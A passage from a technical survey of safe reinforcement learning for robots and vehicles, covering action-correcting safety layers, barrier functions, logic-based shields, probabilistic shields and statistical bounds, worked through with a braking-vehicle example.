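inequalities, where N is the number of simulated steps, n_S the number of safety constraints, n_B the number of conditions that define the base set, and m the number of motor commands. With 100 steps, one ceiling and four commands, this gives 110. For a fixed number of commands, the solver's work grows in proportion to the number of inequalities. The layer must also compute how the simulated path shifts when its starting state changes, which takes work proportional to N·n³ for n state variables. Going from 10 variables to the 36 of the four-legged robot would multiply that part by about 47.

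Adding constraints also increases computation only modestly. Yun and colleagues added a wall on each side of the quadrotor, which raised the number of inequalities to 312. Training the task policy took 13% longer and each decision took 32% longer. All 10,000 test runs were safe, with a position error of 0.74 metres. Because a single backup path has to satisfy all the constraints, this approach also handles the vehicle caught between a wall and a truck. However, the engineers had to design a new base set and train a new backup policy.

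On one older-model graphics card, training the backup policy took 14 minutes for the vehicle and 40 minutes for the quadrotor. Training the task policy took 4.4 and 12.8 hours, respectively. The trained policies took 0.34 and 0.62 milliseconds per decision, well within their control steps of 50 and 20 milliseconds.

These formulas don't capture how hard it is to learn a backup policy that recovers from most safe states. In ten dimensions, Yun and colleagues could no longer measure the recoverable set on a grid and sampled only near the loop, so nobody knows what share of the quadrotor's maximal safe set it covers. This simulated quadrotor is the largest system with a guarantee for every recoverable state, but the guarantee requires an exact model and excludes every safe state from which this one backup policy fails. The 36-variable robot is the largest system on hardware, and its safety depends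 on an adversary that may not have found every way to make it fail.

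## Safety layers that correct the action

Simulating an escape takes many steps of prediction for every decision. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) proposed a filter that needs much less computation. It predicts one step ahead, then finds the closest acceptable action with a few multiplications. They called it a safety layer because it sits on top of the policy network like one more layer.

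Let m(s) be the margin by which state s satisfies a constraint. A small network reads the state and outputs a vector g(s), with one number per motor command, such that

m(s′) ≈ m(s) + g(s)·a.

The prediction can depend on the state in any way the network can represent, but is linear in the action a. Engineers fit the network on recorded single steps before reinforcement learning starts. At each control step, the layer searches the actions that satisfy m(s) + g·a ≥ 0 for the one closest to the nominal action a₀.

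If a₀ meets this condition, it is the answer. Otherwise the answer lies on the plane m + g·a = 0, and the shortest way to a plane runs at right angles to it, which here means along g. So a = a₀ + λg for some number λ. Inserting this into the equation of the plane gives λ = −(m + g·a₀)/(g·g), and a single formula covers both cases:

a* = a₀ + max(0, −(m + g·a₀)/(g·g))·g.

When there are several constraints, Dalal and colleagues compute λ for each and apply only the largest correction, which is right if at most one constraint is active at a time. A ball rolling diagonally into a corner may have to slow down in two directions, but the formula corrects only one. A general quadratic programming solver can handle both constraints but takes longer.

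The 2018 experiments used four small simulated tasks. In two, the agent set the velocity of a ball that had to follow a moving target while staying inside an interval or a cube. In the other two, it set the thrust of a spaceship that had to reach a target without touching the walls. The layer needed only a network with ten hidden neurons, fitted to 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. With the layer, no evaluation episode ended in a violation in any of the ten training runs per task. Penalties for approaching the walls, tried at six distances, left many violations. Only the agents with the layer learned the spaceship tasks.

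Dalal and colleagues had also tightened the constraints, so that the layer began to correct the ball 0.1 units from the edge of a region one unit wide, and the spaceship 0.05 units from a wall. They say this margin leaves room for evasive action when the object has inertia. They also noticed that a more accurate network did not always make a safer layer. Repeating one random action throughout each episode produced training data that were easier to fit, but the resulting layer worked less well than one trained on data with a new random action at every step.

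### The layer in front of the wall

The published model predicts that the margin stays the same when a = 0. This suits the ball, whose action is its velocity, but a vehicle coasting at 10 m/s loses a metre of margin in every step. If the model predicted d′ = d − 0.005u for the vehicle, the layer would permit every acceleration until 2.5 centimetres remained. Adding a term for the motion that happens without any action corrects this and gives the exact prediction d′ = d − 0.1v − 0.005u.

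At (1.5 m, 10 m/s), the next distance is 0.5 − 0.005u, which is non-negative for every u up to 100. The layer therefore lets the policy accelerate, although a collision is already unavoidable. If the vehicle coasts at 10 m/s and is next measured at 0.9 m, the layer intervenes, but it now requires −0.1 − 0.005u ≥ 0. This means u must be at most −20, and the brakes can only reach −5.

The prediction was exact in both cases, but the constraint failed because it covers only the next position. Adding slack helps, but a fixed slack must be large enough for the highest speed. For speeds up to 10 m/s, it must be 10 metres, so a vehicle moving at 1 m/s must also stay 10 metres from the boundary, even though it could stop within 10 centimetres.

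The long-run margin h = d − v²/10 is a much better constraint for the same layer. At (12 m, 10 m/s), the margin at the next step is 1 − 0.205u − 0.001u². The exact limit is u ≤ 4.77, but a layer that drops the squared term permits 4.88. Applying 4.88 leaves the vehicle 2.4 centimetres short of its stopping distance, so it hits the wall at about 0.5 m/s even if it brakes fully from then on. A small extra margin would cover this error.

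A safety layer that corrects actions is only as good as the constraint it enforces. Yun and colleagues similarly say that using a barrier function is easier than finding one whose safe set is control-invariant when the motor commands have limits.

### Constraints that look further ahead

Chow and colleagues proposed a projection in 2019 that uses a Lyapunov function L of expected cost. Suppose each state has a cost c(s), L is never negative, and the policy satisfies

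c(s) + E[L(s′)] ≤ L(s)

at every state. Adding up these inequalities along a run shows that the expected total cost from the start s₀ is at most L(s₀). If L(s₀) is within the permitted budget, the policy is too. The inequality constrains one step at a time, so after linearising it in the action, an algorithm can project each action onto it. It can also project the parameters of the policy instead.

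This constraint accounts for future states, but it still limits only an average, so the policy may occasionally enter states such as (1.5 m, 10 m/s). Zhao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add that the linear approximation introduces further errors and that the method cannot guarantee zero violations. They were presenting a competing method, but their objection is sound.

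A state-action barrier function B(s, a) avoids the average. By definition, whenever B(s, a) ≥ 0, the next state s′ satisfies the constraint and has at least one allowed action a′ with B(s′, a′) ≥ 0. For the wall, B can be the long-run margin of the next state, which is 1 − 0.205u − 0.001u² at (12 m, 10 m/s).

Like a safety critic, B takes the action as an input, so the filter needs no model of the dynamics while it runs. This B is also concave in u, so the permitted actions form a single interval, and finding the closest one is an easy convex problem that needs no linearisation. A designer can get the same benefit by choosing a network architecture that is concave in the action, although this excludes some safe actions. Taking the action as an input makes the proof harder, however, because it must cover states and actions together.

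The implicit safe set algorithm of Zhao and colleagues needs no formula for the dynamics at all, only a simulator that returns the next state for a given state and action. It was designed for robots that avoid obstacles in a plane. With positive values meaning safe, its margin is

h = dⁿ − d_minⁿ − σ + k·ḋ,

where d is the distance to the obstacle, ḋ the rate at which it changes, d_min the smallest permitted distance, and n, σ and k are positive numbers to choose. A design rule links these numbers to the top speed and the braking limit, so that some action can always stop h from falling once it has reached zero. For n = 1 the rule reduces to k ≥ v_max/5 in the wall example. With a top speed of 10 m/s and σ close to zero, this gives h = d − 2v. Full braking then changes h at the rate 10 − v, which is never negative. The price is a large safety distance: 20 metres at 10 m/s, where 10 would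 do, and 10 metres at 5 m/s, where 2.5 would do.

When the nominal action fails the test, the algorithm searches outwards from it in several random directions, doubling the step each time. At (20.5 m, 10 m/s), the exact safety limit is u ≤ −2.44. Starting from a nominal action of 5 with a first step of 0.5, the search tries 4.5, 3.5, 1.5 and −2.5. The last is safe, so the algorithm repeatedly halves the interval between 1.5 and −2.5 until it is close enough to the limit. With a first step of 1, the search would jump from −2 to −10, outside the permitted range, and drop that direction. If every direction fails, the algorithm tries increasingly fine grids of actions until it finds a safe one.

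Zhao and colleagues prove that the robot never leaves the safe set, under several assumptions. The robot must be able to produce any acceleration and turning rate within the stated limits, and the simulator must be accurate. At most one obstacle may be critical at a time, so the proof doesn't cover the vehicle between the wall and the truck. The simplest version also assumes a negligible time step, while a more general one allows longer steps. On Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, the algorithm had no violations and earned about 95% of the reward of leading safe-learning methods.

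The guarantee weakens if a learned model replaces the simulator. *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* (2022) combines the same search with a Gaussian process and proves that a safe state leads to another safe state with probability 1 − δ. This probability applies to each step, so the risk adds up over a run.

Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, correct actions without a full model. Near the boundary, their method measures how the state is changing under the last action and adjusts that action enough to turn the motion back. They prove that a measurement at one instant is not enough to guarantee safety, but that an arbitrarily short history can be. The method only works if the actions can change the rate of every state variable independently. It doesn't apply to the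 vehicle, which has two state variables and one action, because acceleration can't instantly change how fast the distance is shrinking.

### Projection, replacement and masking

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) distinguishes three ways of restricting an agent to verified actions. Projection executes the safe action closest to the one the agent chose. Replacement executes some other safe action, either a random one or the output of a fail-safe controller. Masking lets the agent choose only from safe actions.

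At (11 m, 10 m/s), accelerations from −5 to 0 are safe. If the policy proposes 4, projection gives u = 0 (coasting), a fail-safe controller gives u = −5 (full braking), and random replacement picks any value between the two. If the policy draws its proposals evenly from −5 to 5, half of the projected actions are exactly 0. With projection, the agent therefore explores the edge of the safe set far more than its interior. Projection also tends to leave few safe actions afterwards. Here, coasting takes the vehicle to (10 m, 10 m/s), where only full braking is safe. Krasowski and colleagues observed this shrinking of the safe action set in their tests.

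Masking is simple with a finite list of actions, since the agent can skip the unsafe ones. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues rescale the whole range of outputs to fit the safe range, which must be a box with the same centre as the original. At (12 m, 10 m/s), the largest such interval is −4.77 to 4.77, which rules out full braking. At (10 m, 10 m/s), no such interval exists, because the only safe action is −5 and the interval must be centred on 0.

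The comparison used an inverted pendulum with two state variables and a quadrotor confined to a vertical plane, with six state variables and two motor commands. All methods used the same control-invariant set, so the tests isolated the effect of the correction. Training used five algorithms, three for continuous actions and two for discrete ones, with ten random seeds each.

No filtered agent left the safe set, while the unfiltered agents still did so occasionally after training converged. On the quadrotor, random replacement earned more reward on average than projection or masking and intervened less often. Masking did well on the pendulum but gave mixed results on the quadrotor. Projection also needed a fallback controller because small numerical errors sometimes left its optimisation without a solution. Based on these results, Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacement unless a suitable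 barrier function or predictive controller already exists.

Both tasks reward the system for staying near a resting point well inside the safe set. This probably favours replacement, which tends to move the system away from the edge of the set. In the PS2-RL tests, where good tracking meant moving along the edge, projection followed the path more closely than a shield that replaced actions, although the two filters also differed in other ways. Neither result shows which correction is better in general.

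### What the learner sees

When a safety layer corrects an action, the learner doesn't observe some of the consequences of the action it proposed. At (11 m, 10 m/s), projection turns proposals of 1, 3 and 5 into the same u = 0, so all three lead to the same next state and reward. The learner therefore can't learn from this experience that 5 was worse than 1.

The formula for the safety layer shows how much information disappears. While the constraint is active, a small change Δa₀ in the proposal changes the executed action by

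Δa* = (I − g·gᵀ/(gᵀ·g))·Δa₀.

The matrix removes the gradient's component along g and keeps the rest. A robot sliding along a wall can still learn how fast to slide, but it gets no gradient for how hard it pushes against the wall. The vehicle has only one motor command, so it gets no gradient at all. Each additional independent active constraint removes another direction from the gradient.

Differentiable projection calculates the policy's gradient through the correction, as PS2-RL does. This gives the correct gradient for the executed action but cannot restore the missing directions, because the executed action does not depend on them. According to Krasowski and colleagues, Gros and colleagues found that methods that learn the value of each action can leave their updates unchanged under projection. Policy-gradient methods need the projection in their gradient to learn stably.

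A penalty for intervention supplies the missing signal. If the learner loses reward in proportion to the distance between the proposed and the executed action, a proposal of 5 is penalised more than one of 1, and both are penalised more than one of 0. In principle, this does not change which behaviour is best, because for any policy that relies on the filter, another could propose the corrected actions itself, behave identically and incur no penalty. In practice, a policy that adds random noise to its actions is penalised whenever the noise crosses the limit, so it may learn to stay further from the limit. Krasowski and colleagues found that a constant penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection, and that agents trained with it outperformed the average unfiltered agent. They warn that other tasks may need more careful tuning.

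When a safety layer changes an action, the learner can record either the proposed action or the executed one. Suppose the policy proposes 5 and a fail-safe controller brakes by executing −5. If the learner stores the proposal, as Recovery RL does, it attributes the effects of braking to 5. Storing −5 describes the physics correctly, but the current policy might never have chosen that action, which violates an assumption of algorithms that learn only from their current policy's behaviour. The learner also gets no data about proposing 5 and may continue to overrate it. In the quadrotor benchmark, storing the executed action helped when the safety layer projected actions and hurt when it replaced them, perhaps because replacement changes actions more.

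In *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) train the value network on the executed action. An extra training term pulls the policy's proposed actions towards the permitted set, so that the policy depends less and less on the filter. The filter applies a barrier condition to a learned model that represents nonlinear motion as linear motion in a larger set of features. In cart-pole balancing and target tracking, the method had no violations, and its reward matched or exceeded that of an unconstrained learner. These results are encouraging, though the cart-pole has only four state variables.

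### Offering only certified controllers

A designer can avoid corrections altogether by giving the agent only safe choices. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) does this for a quadcopter with 14 state variables that has to reach a hovering position. At each step, the agent picks a feedback controller from a finite library instead of setting thrust or torque. Each controller is proven to keep the tracking error within a bounded set. The agent can therefore use an ordinary algorithm for discrete actions. In simulation, learning improved the flight and reduced unnecessary switching between controllers, and every policy tested stayed safe.

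Tsai and colleagues prove safety only when one controller stays active, although they claim it for any sequence of choices. They construct a separate Lyapunov function for each controller, with level sets that are ellipsoids whose shapes differ between controllers. A state near the tip of one ellipsoid may lie outside another, and the second controller could then carry the system out of the first ellipsoid before bringing it back. Extending the proof to free switching would require one Lyapunov function that decreases under every controller in the library, or a minimum time between switches.

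The restriction also limits performance, because the agent can do no better than the best sequence of controllers in the library, however long it trains.

### Why a perfect filter costs nothing in the end

Many researchers have assumed that a filter lowers the performance a learner can reach. Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect one does not. A perfect filter is the ideal one from the wall example: it overrides an action only if that action could take the system out of the maximal safe set, and the substitute always keeps the system inside. Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment, so the learner faces a new task in which every proposal has a safe effect. They prove three things about this filtered task:

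- The system stays in the maximal safe set throughout training, whichever learning algorithm proposes the actions.
- An algorithm that is guaranteed to converge on ordinary tasks of this type also converges on the filtered one.
- A policy whose return is within ε of the best in the filtered task, executed through the same filter, is within ε of the best safe policy in the original task.

The best return in the filtered task equals the best return a safe policy can earn without the filter. The best safe policy proposes only safe actions, which the filter never changes, so it earns the same return in both tasks. The best return in the filtered task is therefore at least as high. It cannot be higher, because the system executes only safe actions whatever a policy proposes, so every policy in the filtered task behaves like some safe policy.

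This argument holds whichever safe action the filter substitutes. Projection and replacement allow the same best return if both are perfect, so the differences in the quadrotor benchmark are in how quickly and reliably an algorithm learns. A missing gradient can delay learning for a long time without lowering the best achievable return.

The premises are demanding. Every training run must start in the maximal safe set. The dynamics, rewards and filter must not change over time, and the rewards must be bounded. The learning algorithm must converge to an optimal policy, which nobody can guarantee for most deep networks. Above all, a perfect filter must be available, and nobody can compute one for most robots.

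### When the filter is cautious or wrong

If a filter is sound but too cautious, the same comparison works for a smaller set. The learner can reach the best policy that the filter would not change, provided the filter always has a permitted action that keeps the system in the filter's own control-invariant set. Suppose the filter requires d ≥ v²/6 instead of v²/10. A vehicle at (16.7 m, 10 m/s) must then brake at once and takes 3.3 seconds to stop at the wall. Under the perfect filter, it could coast for 0.67 seconds and then brake for 2, arriving 0.67 seconds earlier, which more training cannot achieve under the cautious filter.

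If a learned filter sometimes classifies unsafe actions as safe, the first guarantee no longer holds, and the best policy in the filtered task may be one that exploits those errors. The assumption that the task stays the same also fails if the filter keeps learning alongside the policy.

Oh and colleagues tested two imperfect filters with a simulated two-wheel-drive car. In one task, the car had to reach a goal among four pillars, and in the other it had to drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. Both filters used the same kind of learned escape policy. One used a learned safety value function to check each proposed action, while the other simulated the escape until the car stopped. The researchers trained each version five times.

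The filter with the simulated escape had no violations in either task. The one with the learned value function had some, though fewer than CPO or an ordinary learner whose episodes ended at each violation. Policies trained behind either filter earned at least as much reward as these two. On the circle task, the simulated escape led to faster learning and a clearly higher final reward, probably because the filter prevented many crashes into the wall.

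These results support the practical advice to train behind a permissive filter. They don't test the equality in the theorem, because neither filter is perfect and nobody knows the return of the best safe policy in these tasks. The simulated escape also used the environment itself as its model, an advantage a real car would lack.

### More motor commands and more constraints

Correcting an action takes little computation as long as the constraints are linear in the action. The closed-form solution takes a few operations, and the computation for a quadratic program grows polynomially with the number of commands and constraints. Searching for a safe action in a simulator can take far more computation. If the safe range covers a tenth of each command's full range, finding a safe action on a grid may take 10 attempts with one command and a million with six. Zhao and colleagues shorten the wait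 by running attempts in parallel, but this doesn't reduce the number of attempts.

Among the systems in this section, the car tasks have the most inputs, with more than 40 sensor readings. The quadcopter, with 14 state variables, is the largest system with a claimed proof. Both are simulated. The car's filter rejected some safe actions and needed an exact simulator, while the quadcopter's agent did not control the motors directly. Krasowski and colleagues found 47 papers on learning with hard safety guarantees and concluded that few dealt with high-dimensional nonlinear systems or real machines.

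## Shields built from a model of the task

A safety layer picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one, so it needs a measure of distance between actions. Such a measure is no use for a valve that is either open or closed. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, proposed a filter, called a shield, that doesn't need one. The shield lists the permitted actions for every situation. Before learning starts, a program computes these lists from a written safety rule and a simplified model of the task. The shield needs no labelled examples, which a safety classifier uses instead of a model.

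### A rule, a model and a game

The rule is a formula in linear temporal logic, which adds time operators to "and", "or" and "if". G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". For the wall, the rule is G(d ≥ 0).

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a 100-litre water tank that loses between 0 and 1 litre per second. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. For closing, the last requirement is

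G( (open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close) ),

which means that a valve that has just closed stays closed for two more one-second steps. No constraint on the water level alone can express this, because whether the valve may open at 50 litres depends on when it last closed. A program therefore translates the formula into an automaton, a finite set of states that record the relevant history.

A second automaton, the abstraction, describes which observations can follow each action. It needs no probabilities and can omit whatever doesn't affect the rule, such as the heater's energy use, which the agent has to learn. The amount of computation needed to build the shield therefore depends on the rule and the abstraction rather than the full system.

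The two automata together define a game, which has 602 states in this example. An imaginary opponent picks each observation from those the abstraction allows, and the controller picks the valve setting. A program first deletes the states that break the rule. It then repeatedly deletes every state in which some observation would leave the controller with no action that leads to a remaining state, until there are no more such states. This is the backward computation of the safety value function with only two values, safe and unsafe. The shield permits exactly the actions that lead to a remaining state.

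In the tank, the shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres and the level must stay below 100. It also blocks closing the valve when the level is below 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow can remove 3 litres.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that if the tank behaves as the abstraction allows, no run breaks the rule during or after training, whatever the agent proposes. But if the inflow can reach 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. The game treats any observation outside the abstraction as a win for the controller, so the guarantee doesn't cover such cases.

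They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if the rule could then be broken in some environment consistent with the abstraction and the observations so far. The shield may therefore block actions that are safe in the real environment. For example, if the real inflow never exceeds 1.2 litres per second, opening the valve at 95 litres would be safe, but the shield still forbids it.

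The shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions before each choice, which is called masking, or replace a forbidden action after the agent chooses it. In the second case, the agent can rank its actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked permitted one.

### From states to cells

A finite game cannot have a separate state for every distance and speed, so researchers divide the state space into cells. A cell satisfies the constraint only if every state in it does. If an action can lead from even one state in a cell to a state in another cell, the game must include that move. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) state in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* that, under these rules, a strategy that wins the game on the cells is also safe for the continuous system.

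The shield therefore treats every state in a cell as if it were the worst one. In the cell covering distances from 10 to 11 m and speeds from 9 to 10 m/s, the worst state is the corner (10 m, 10 m/s), where the vehicle has just enough room to stop. At the centre, (10.5 m, 9.5 m/s), it has 1.5 metres more than it needs, but the shield treats it as if it had no room to spare.

The game also repeats this rounding at every step. One step of full braking slows a vehicle from 9.8 to 9.3 m/s and brings it almost a metre closer to the wall. The vehicle is still in the 9–10 m/s band, and the cell records only the band, so the opponent can assume 9.8 m/s again at the next step. In the game, the vehicle can therefore brake forever without leaving the band. On this grid, no cell counts as safe for a vehicle moving towards the wall, however far away it is.

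With speed bands of 0.5 m/s, full braking always takes the vehicle to the next lower band, so the only remaining rounding error is in distance. With distance cells 1 metre long, the vehicle can lose a whole cell in each of the 20 braking steps. From just under 10 m/s, the shield then requires 20 metres instead of 10. Cells of 10 centimetres reduce this to 11 metres, and cells of 1 centimetre to 10.1. For distances up to 100 metres and speeds up to 20 m/s, these three grids have 4,000, 40,000 and 400,000 cells.

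The tool from *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) lets users choose a separate cell size for each variable. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) changes the variables instead, and notes that a simple grid may work in the new variables even when no grid works in the original ones. In the wall example, one could replace d with the long-run margin h = d − v²/10. Full braking keeps h constant, so even a coarse grid with a cell border at h = 0 gives the exact safe set. But defining h this way requires the formula that the shield was supposed to make unnecessary.

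### Finding every possible move

Brorholt and colleagues computed shields for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden jumps. In their main example, a player has to keep a ball bouncing, though it loses a random share of its speed at each bounce. Every 0.1 s, the player can hit the ball downwards if it is at least 4 metres up.

The program JuliaReach computes a set that contains every possible successor of a cell, so the resulting shield is safe by construction. For a grid of 3.6 million cells, this took 41 hours, or about 20 milliseconds for each combination of cell and action. With larger internal time steps, the computation took 24.5 hours but classified the starting state as unsafe.

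Brorholt and colleagues propose a faster method that simulates one step from evenly spaced points in each cell and records where each point ends up. With four points per dimension, it took 19 minutes on the same grid. But sampling can miss a possible move, which makes the game too easy for the controller. The safety theorem then no longer applies to the real system.

They tested each shield on a million episodes with an agent that acted at random. They found an unsafe run on the coarser grid of 900,000 cells with two points per dimension. They found none with four or more points on that grid, or with any setting tried on the finer grid. A million episodes without a failure imply, with 99% confidence, that this agent's failure rate is below about five in a million. They chose random actions because a trained agent may avoid danger on its own and so test the shield less. However, an agent trained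 for reward may also exploit an unsafe move that the shield fails to block and that random actions rarely reach.

A shield can pass such a test without solving the complete game, as happened with a voltage converter. On the coarsest grid, the program produced a shield using two points per dimension, and it passed all the episodes. With three points, the program found additional moves and concluded that no strategy on this grid was safe from the starting state.

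Their comparison also favours training with the shield. In a car-following task, an agent trained behind the shield had a 39% lower cost than one given the shield only after training. Optimising how the second agent chose among permitted actions lowered its cost by only 5%.

### What a probability threshold means

In the game, the opponent can choose any possible outcome, however unlikely, so no state is safe if disturbances are unbounded. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) instead uses probabilistic model checking, which computes the probability of an event in a finite model. For each action, a program can calculate the lowest probability of failure that later actions could achieve. A probabilistic shield compares this probability with a threshold.

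Suppose that each time the vehicle brakes, it has a 99% chance of decelerating at 5 m/s² and a 1% chance of decelerating at only 4 m/s². At 10 m/s, a shield with a threshold of 0 requires the vehicle to start braking at least 12.5 metres from the wall, while a threshold of 1% lets it wait until 10 metres. The threshold limits the risk of one decision if the system behaves as safely as possible afterwards, but the policy may take similar risks later, and these add up over a run.

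A fixed threshold can also block every action, for example when even the safest one has a 5% risk and the threshold is lower. A relative threshold avoids this by permitting every action whose risk is at most a chosen multiple of the lowest available risk. But it permits an action with a 50% risk if no other action is safer.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates these steps for small grid worlds. In one, an agent on slippery ground has to avoid lava. The software generates the model from the environment, and a model checker calculates the minimum probability of ever reaching the lava. It does this once, before training. A second world contains an adversary, and there the calculation is based on the adversary's worst-case behavior. The agent doesn't have to learn to evade the adversary by trial and error, but the method still requires a complete finite model.

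### Replacing the finite model with a learned one

When nobody can write down such a model, the agent can learn one from data. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) build on their 2023 work on approximate model-based shielding, which used learned world models to extend shields to tasks with visual input. They note that such methods have some theory behind them but often lack strict guarantees.

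One way to check an action in a random or learned model is to simulate many possible futures. To show with confidence 1 − δ that the risk is at most ε, a shield needs

K ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)) + 1

simulations, all without failure. For ε = 0.0001 and 99% confidence, that is about 46,000 simulations per decision. Even then, the result describes the model and not the real system.

The 2026 method avoids this sampling. Like model predictive shielding, it asks whether a backup policy could return the system to a control-invariant set, but it learns the dynamics with Gaussian processes, one for each state variable. The check works as follows:

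1. Starting from the measured state, the shield predicts the mean and covariance of the next state under the proposed action.
2. It repeats the prediction for up to N steps of the backup policy. At each step, it replaces the true distribution with a normal distribution of the same mean and covariance.
3. It draws an ellipsoid around each mean, whose size depends on the permitted risk per step.
4. It accepts the proposed action if every ellipsoid lies in the constraint set and the last one lies in the control-invariant set. Otherwise it applies the backup policy.

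Suppose the model predicts that the vehicle will stop 1 metre from the wall. With the default setting of 3.82 standard deviations, the shield accepts this if the standard deviation of the stopping point is at most 26 centimetres. Early in training, the standard deviation might be 50 centimetres, and the shield would require a predicted gap of 1.9 metres. The required gap shrinks as the data accumulate.

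### The bound and its assumptions

Under the theorem, a whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − Σεₜ, where εₜ is the permitted risk at step t. Goodall and Belardinelli give lower bounds of 98% for the cart-pole task, which has runs of 200 steps, and 90% for tasks with 1,000 steps. They report using εₜ = 0.00001, but these bounds match 0.0001, the default in their list of settings.

Four assumptions support the bound:

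- The run starts in a control-invariant set that the backup policy never leaves, whatever disturbances occur within the stated bounds.
- The dynamics are Lipschitz continuous.
- The Gaussian processes are well calibrated, meaning that their errors stay within the predicted uncertainty. This holds with probability at least 1 − δ, which adds a further chance of failure.
- The true distributions are close enough to normal for skewness and heavier tails to be negligible.

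The first assumption weakens the claim that the method works with unknown dynamics. In the experiments, Goodall and Belardinelli derived the backup policies from the simulators' dynamics. An engineer with a real machine would need at least a reliable local model.

Calibration fails at the start of training, when there is little data. The replay buffer begins with random experience, and Goodall and Belardinelli report temporary violations early on. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the period when a real vehicle would most need it.

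They tested the assumption of normality. In the first obstacle task, the predicted distributions failed the test at 13 of 21 steps, including the last nine. With 5,000 samples per step, the test detects even small deviations, and the measured skewness was small. But the bound depends on events with a probability of one in ten thousand, and a small deviation from normality can change that probability considerably.

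The size of the ellipsoids is another problem. The value 3.82 comes from the normal curve for one variable and is adequate for a single straight boundary, but with four variables the ellipsoid contains only 99.4% of a normal distribution, not the claimed 99.99%. The risks also add up across the several boundaries of a box and the many steps of an escape, so the argument supports a weaker bound than the one stated.

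### Results on ten tasks

After training, the Gaussian-process shield had no recorded violations in any of ten simulated tasks, each repeated with five random seeds. The table shows the average return for five of these tasks, with the share of safe runs in brackets. Model predictive shielding was also always safe, but it used the exact dynamics and was tested without noise or disturbances.

| Task | State variables | Gaussian-process shield | Model predictive shielding | CPO | Lagrangian method |
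|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with pole, target speed | 4 | 30.7 (100%) | 43.2 (100%) | 152.0 (98%) | 171.0 (81%) |
| Car in a valley | 2 | 91.3 (100%) | 85.1 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88%) |
| Obstacle in the way | 4 | 22.9 (100%) | −1.8 (100%) | 15.3 (94%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| Road with speed limit | 2 | 23.0 (100%) | 22.7 (100%) | 22.9 (97%) | 22.9 (0%) |
| One-legged hopper | 11 | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (98%) | 624 (0%) |

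The shield gives up almost no reward for safety on the road task, but on the cart task with a target speed it earns about a fifth of what CPO earns. CPO and the Lagrangian method had no backup policy or invariant set.

The hopper's perfect score is misleading because the learned policy never acted. The shield intervened at every step, since its invariant set was so small that it classified almost every state as unrecoverable. The backup controller kept the robot upright for 1,000 steps and collected the reward for not falling.

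Nobody had proved that this set was invariant, either. Goodall and Belardinelli tested each candidate set with 256 simulated runs, and even if none of them failed, the true failure rate could be about 1%. The hopper's result is therefore empirical and lacks the proof that the theorem requires.

### How the work grows

As with any grid, the number of cells in a grid-based shield grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 cells per variable, two actions and 20 milliseconds per cell-action pair, computing a shield for six variables would take more than 1,000 years. Sampling is faster per cell, but with four points per dimension, each cell needs 16 simulations per action for two variables and 4,096 for six. The set of actions must also be finite.

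The Gaussian-process shield has no cells, and its checking time grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps N. A 20-step check for the cart took 1.7 seconds, compared with 36 seconds for 5,000 simulated futures. A physical cart would need an answer much sooner. Goodall and Belardinelli expect the Gaussian processes to need a lot of computation above about 20 state variables.

The switch to learned dynamics also reduced the range of rules a shield can enforce. The 2026 method can enforce rules about regions of the state space, such as boxes and obstacles, but not rules about history, such as the valve's three-second limit. *RECREG* (2026) addresses recovery-based shielding for regular safety properties, which are rules that a finite automaton can check.

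The largest system in this section is the 11-variable hopper, for which the researchers gave up both the proof and any use of the learned policy. The shield for the bouncing ball is safe by construction, but this guarantee requires a correct model, and the ball has only two state variables.

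## Statistical guarantees for a learned safe set

For the bouncing-ball shield, a million episodes without a failure supported a bound of about five failures in a million. The same calculation can bound the error rate of any learned safe set, including one that nobody can prove correct. A tester draws states from the set at random and simulates the backup controller from each one. A state is bad if its simulation, called a rollout, violates the constraint.

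Let p be the share of bad states in the set. One random state passes with probability 1 − p, and N independent ones all pass with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. If more than a share ε of the set is bad, a test without failures therefore has a probability below (1 − ε)ᴺ. The tester picks a small number β and draws enough states that (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, which means

N ≥ ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

For ε = 1% and β = 0.001, this gives 688 samples. If all 688 pass, the tester can state with 99.9% confidence that at most 1% of the set is bad. Lowering that bound to 0.1% at the same confidence takes 6,905 samples, all of which must pass. Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra samples. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% at ε = 1% takes only 229 more.

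The test also works when some samples fail. With k failures, the bound is the value of ε at which the probability of seeing k or fewer failures drops to β:

Σᵢ₍ᵢ₌₀…ₖ₎ C(N, i)·εⁱ·(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples from N. One failure in 688 raises the bound from 1% to about 1.3%.

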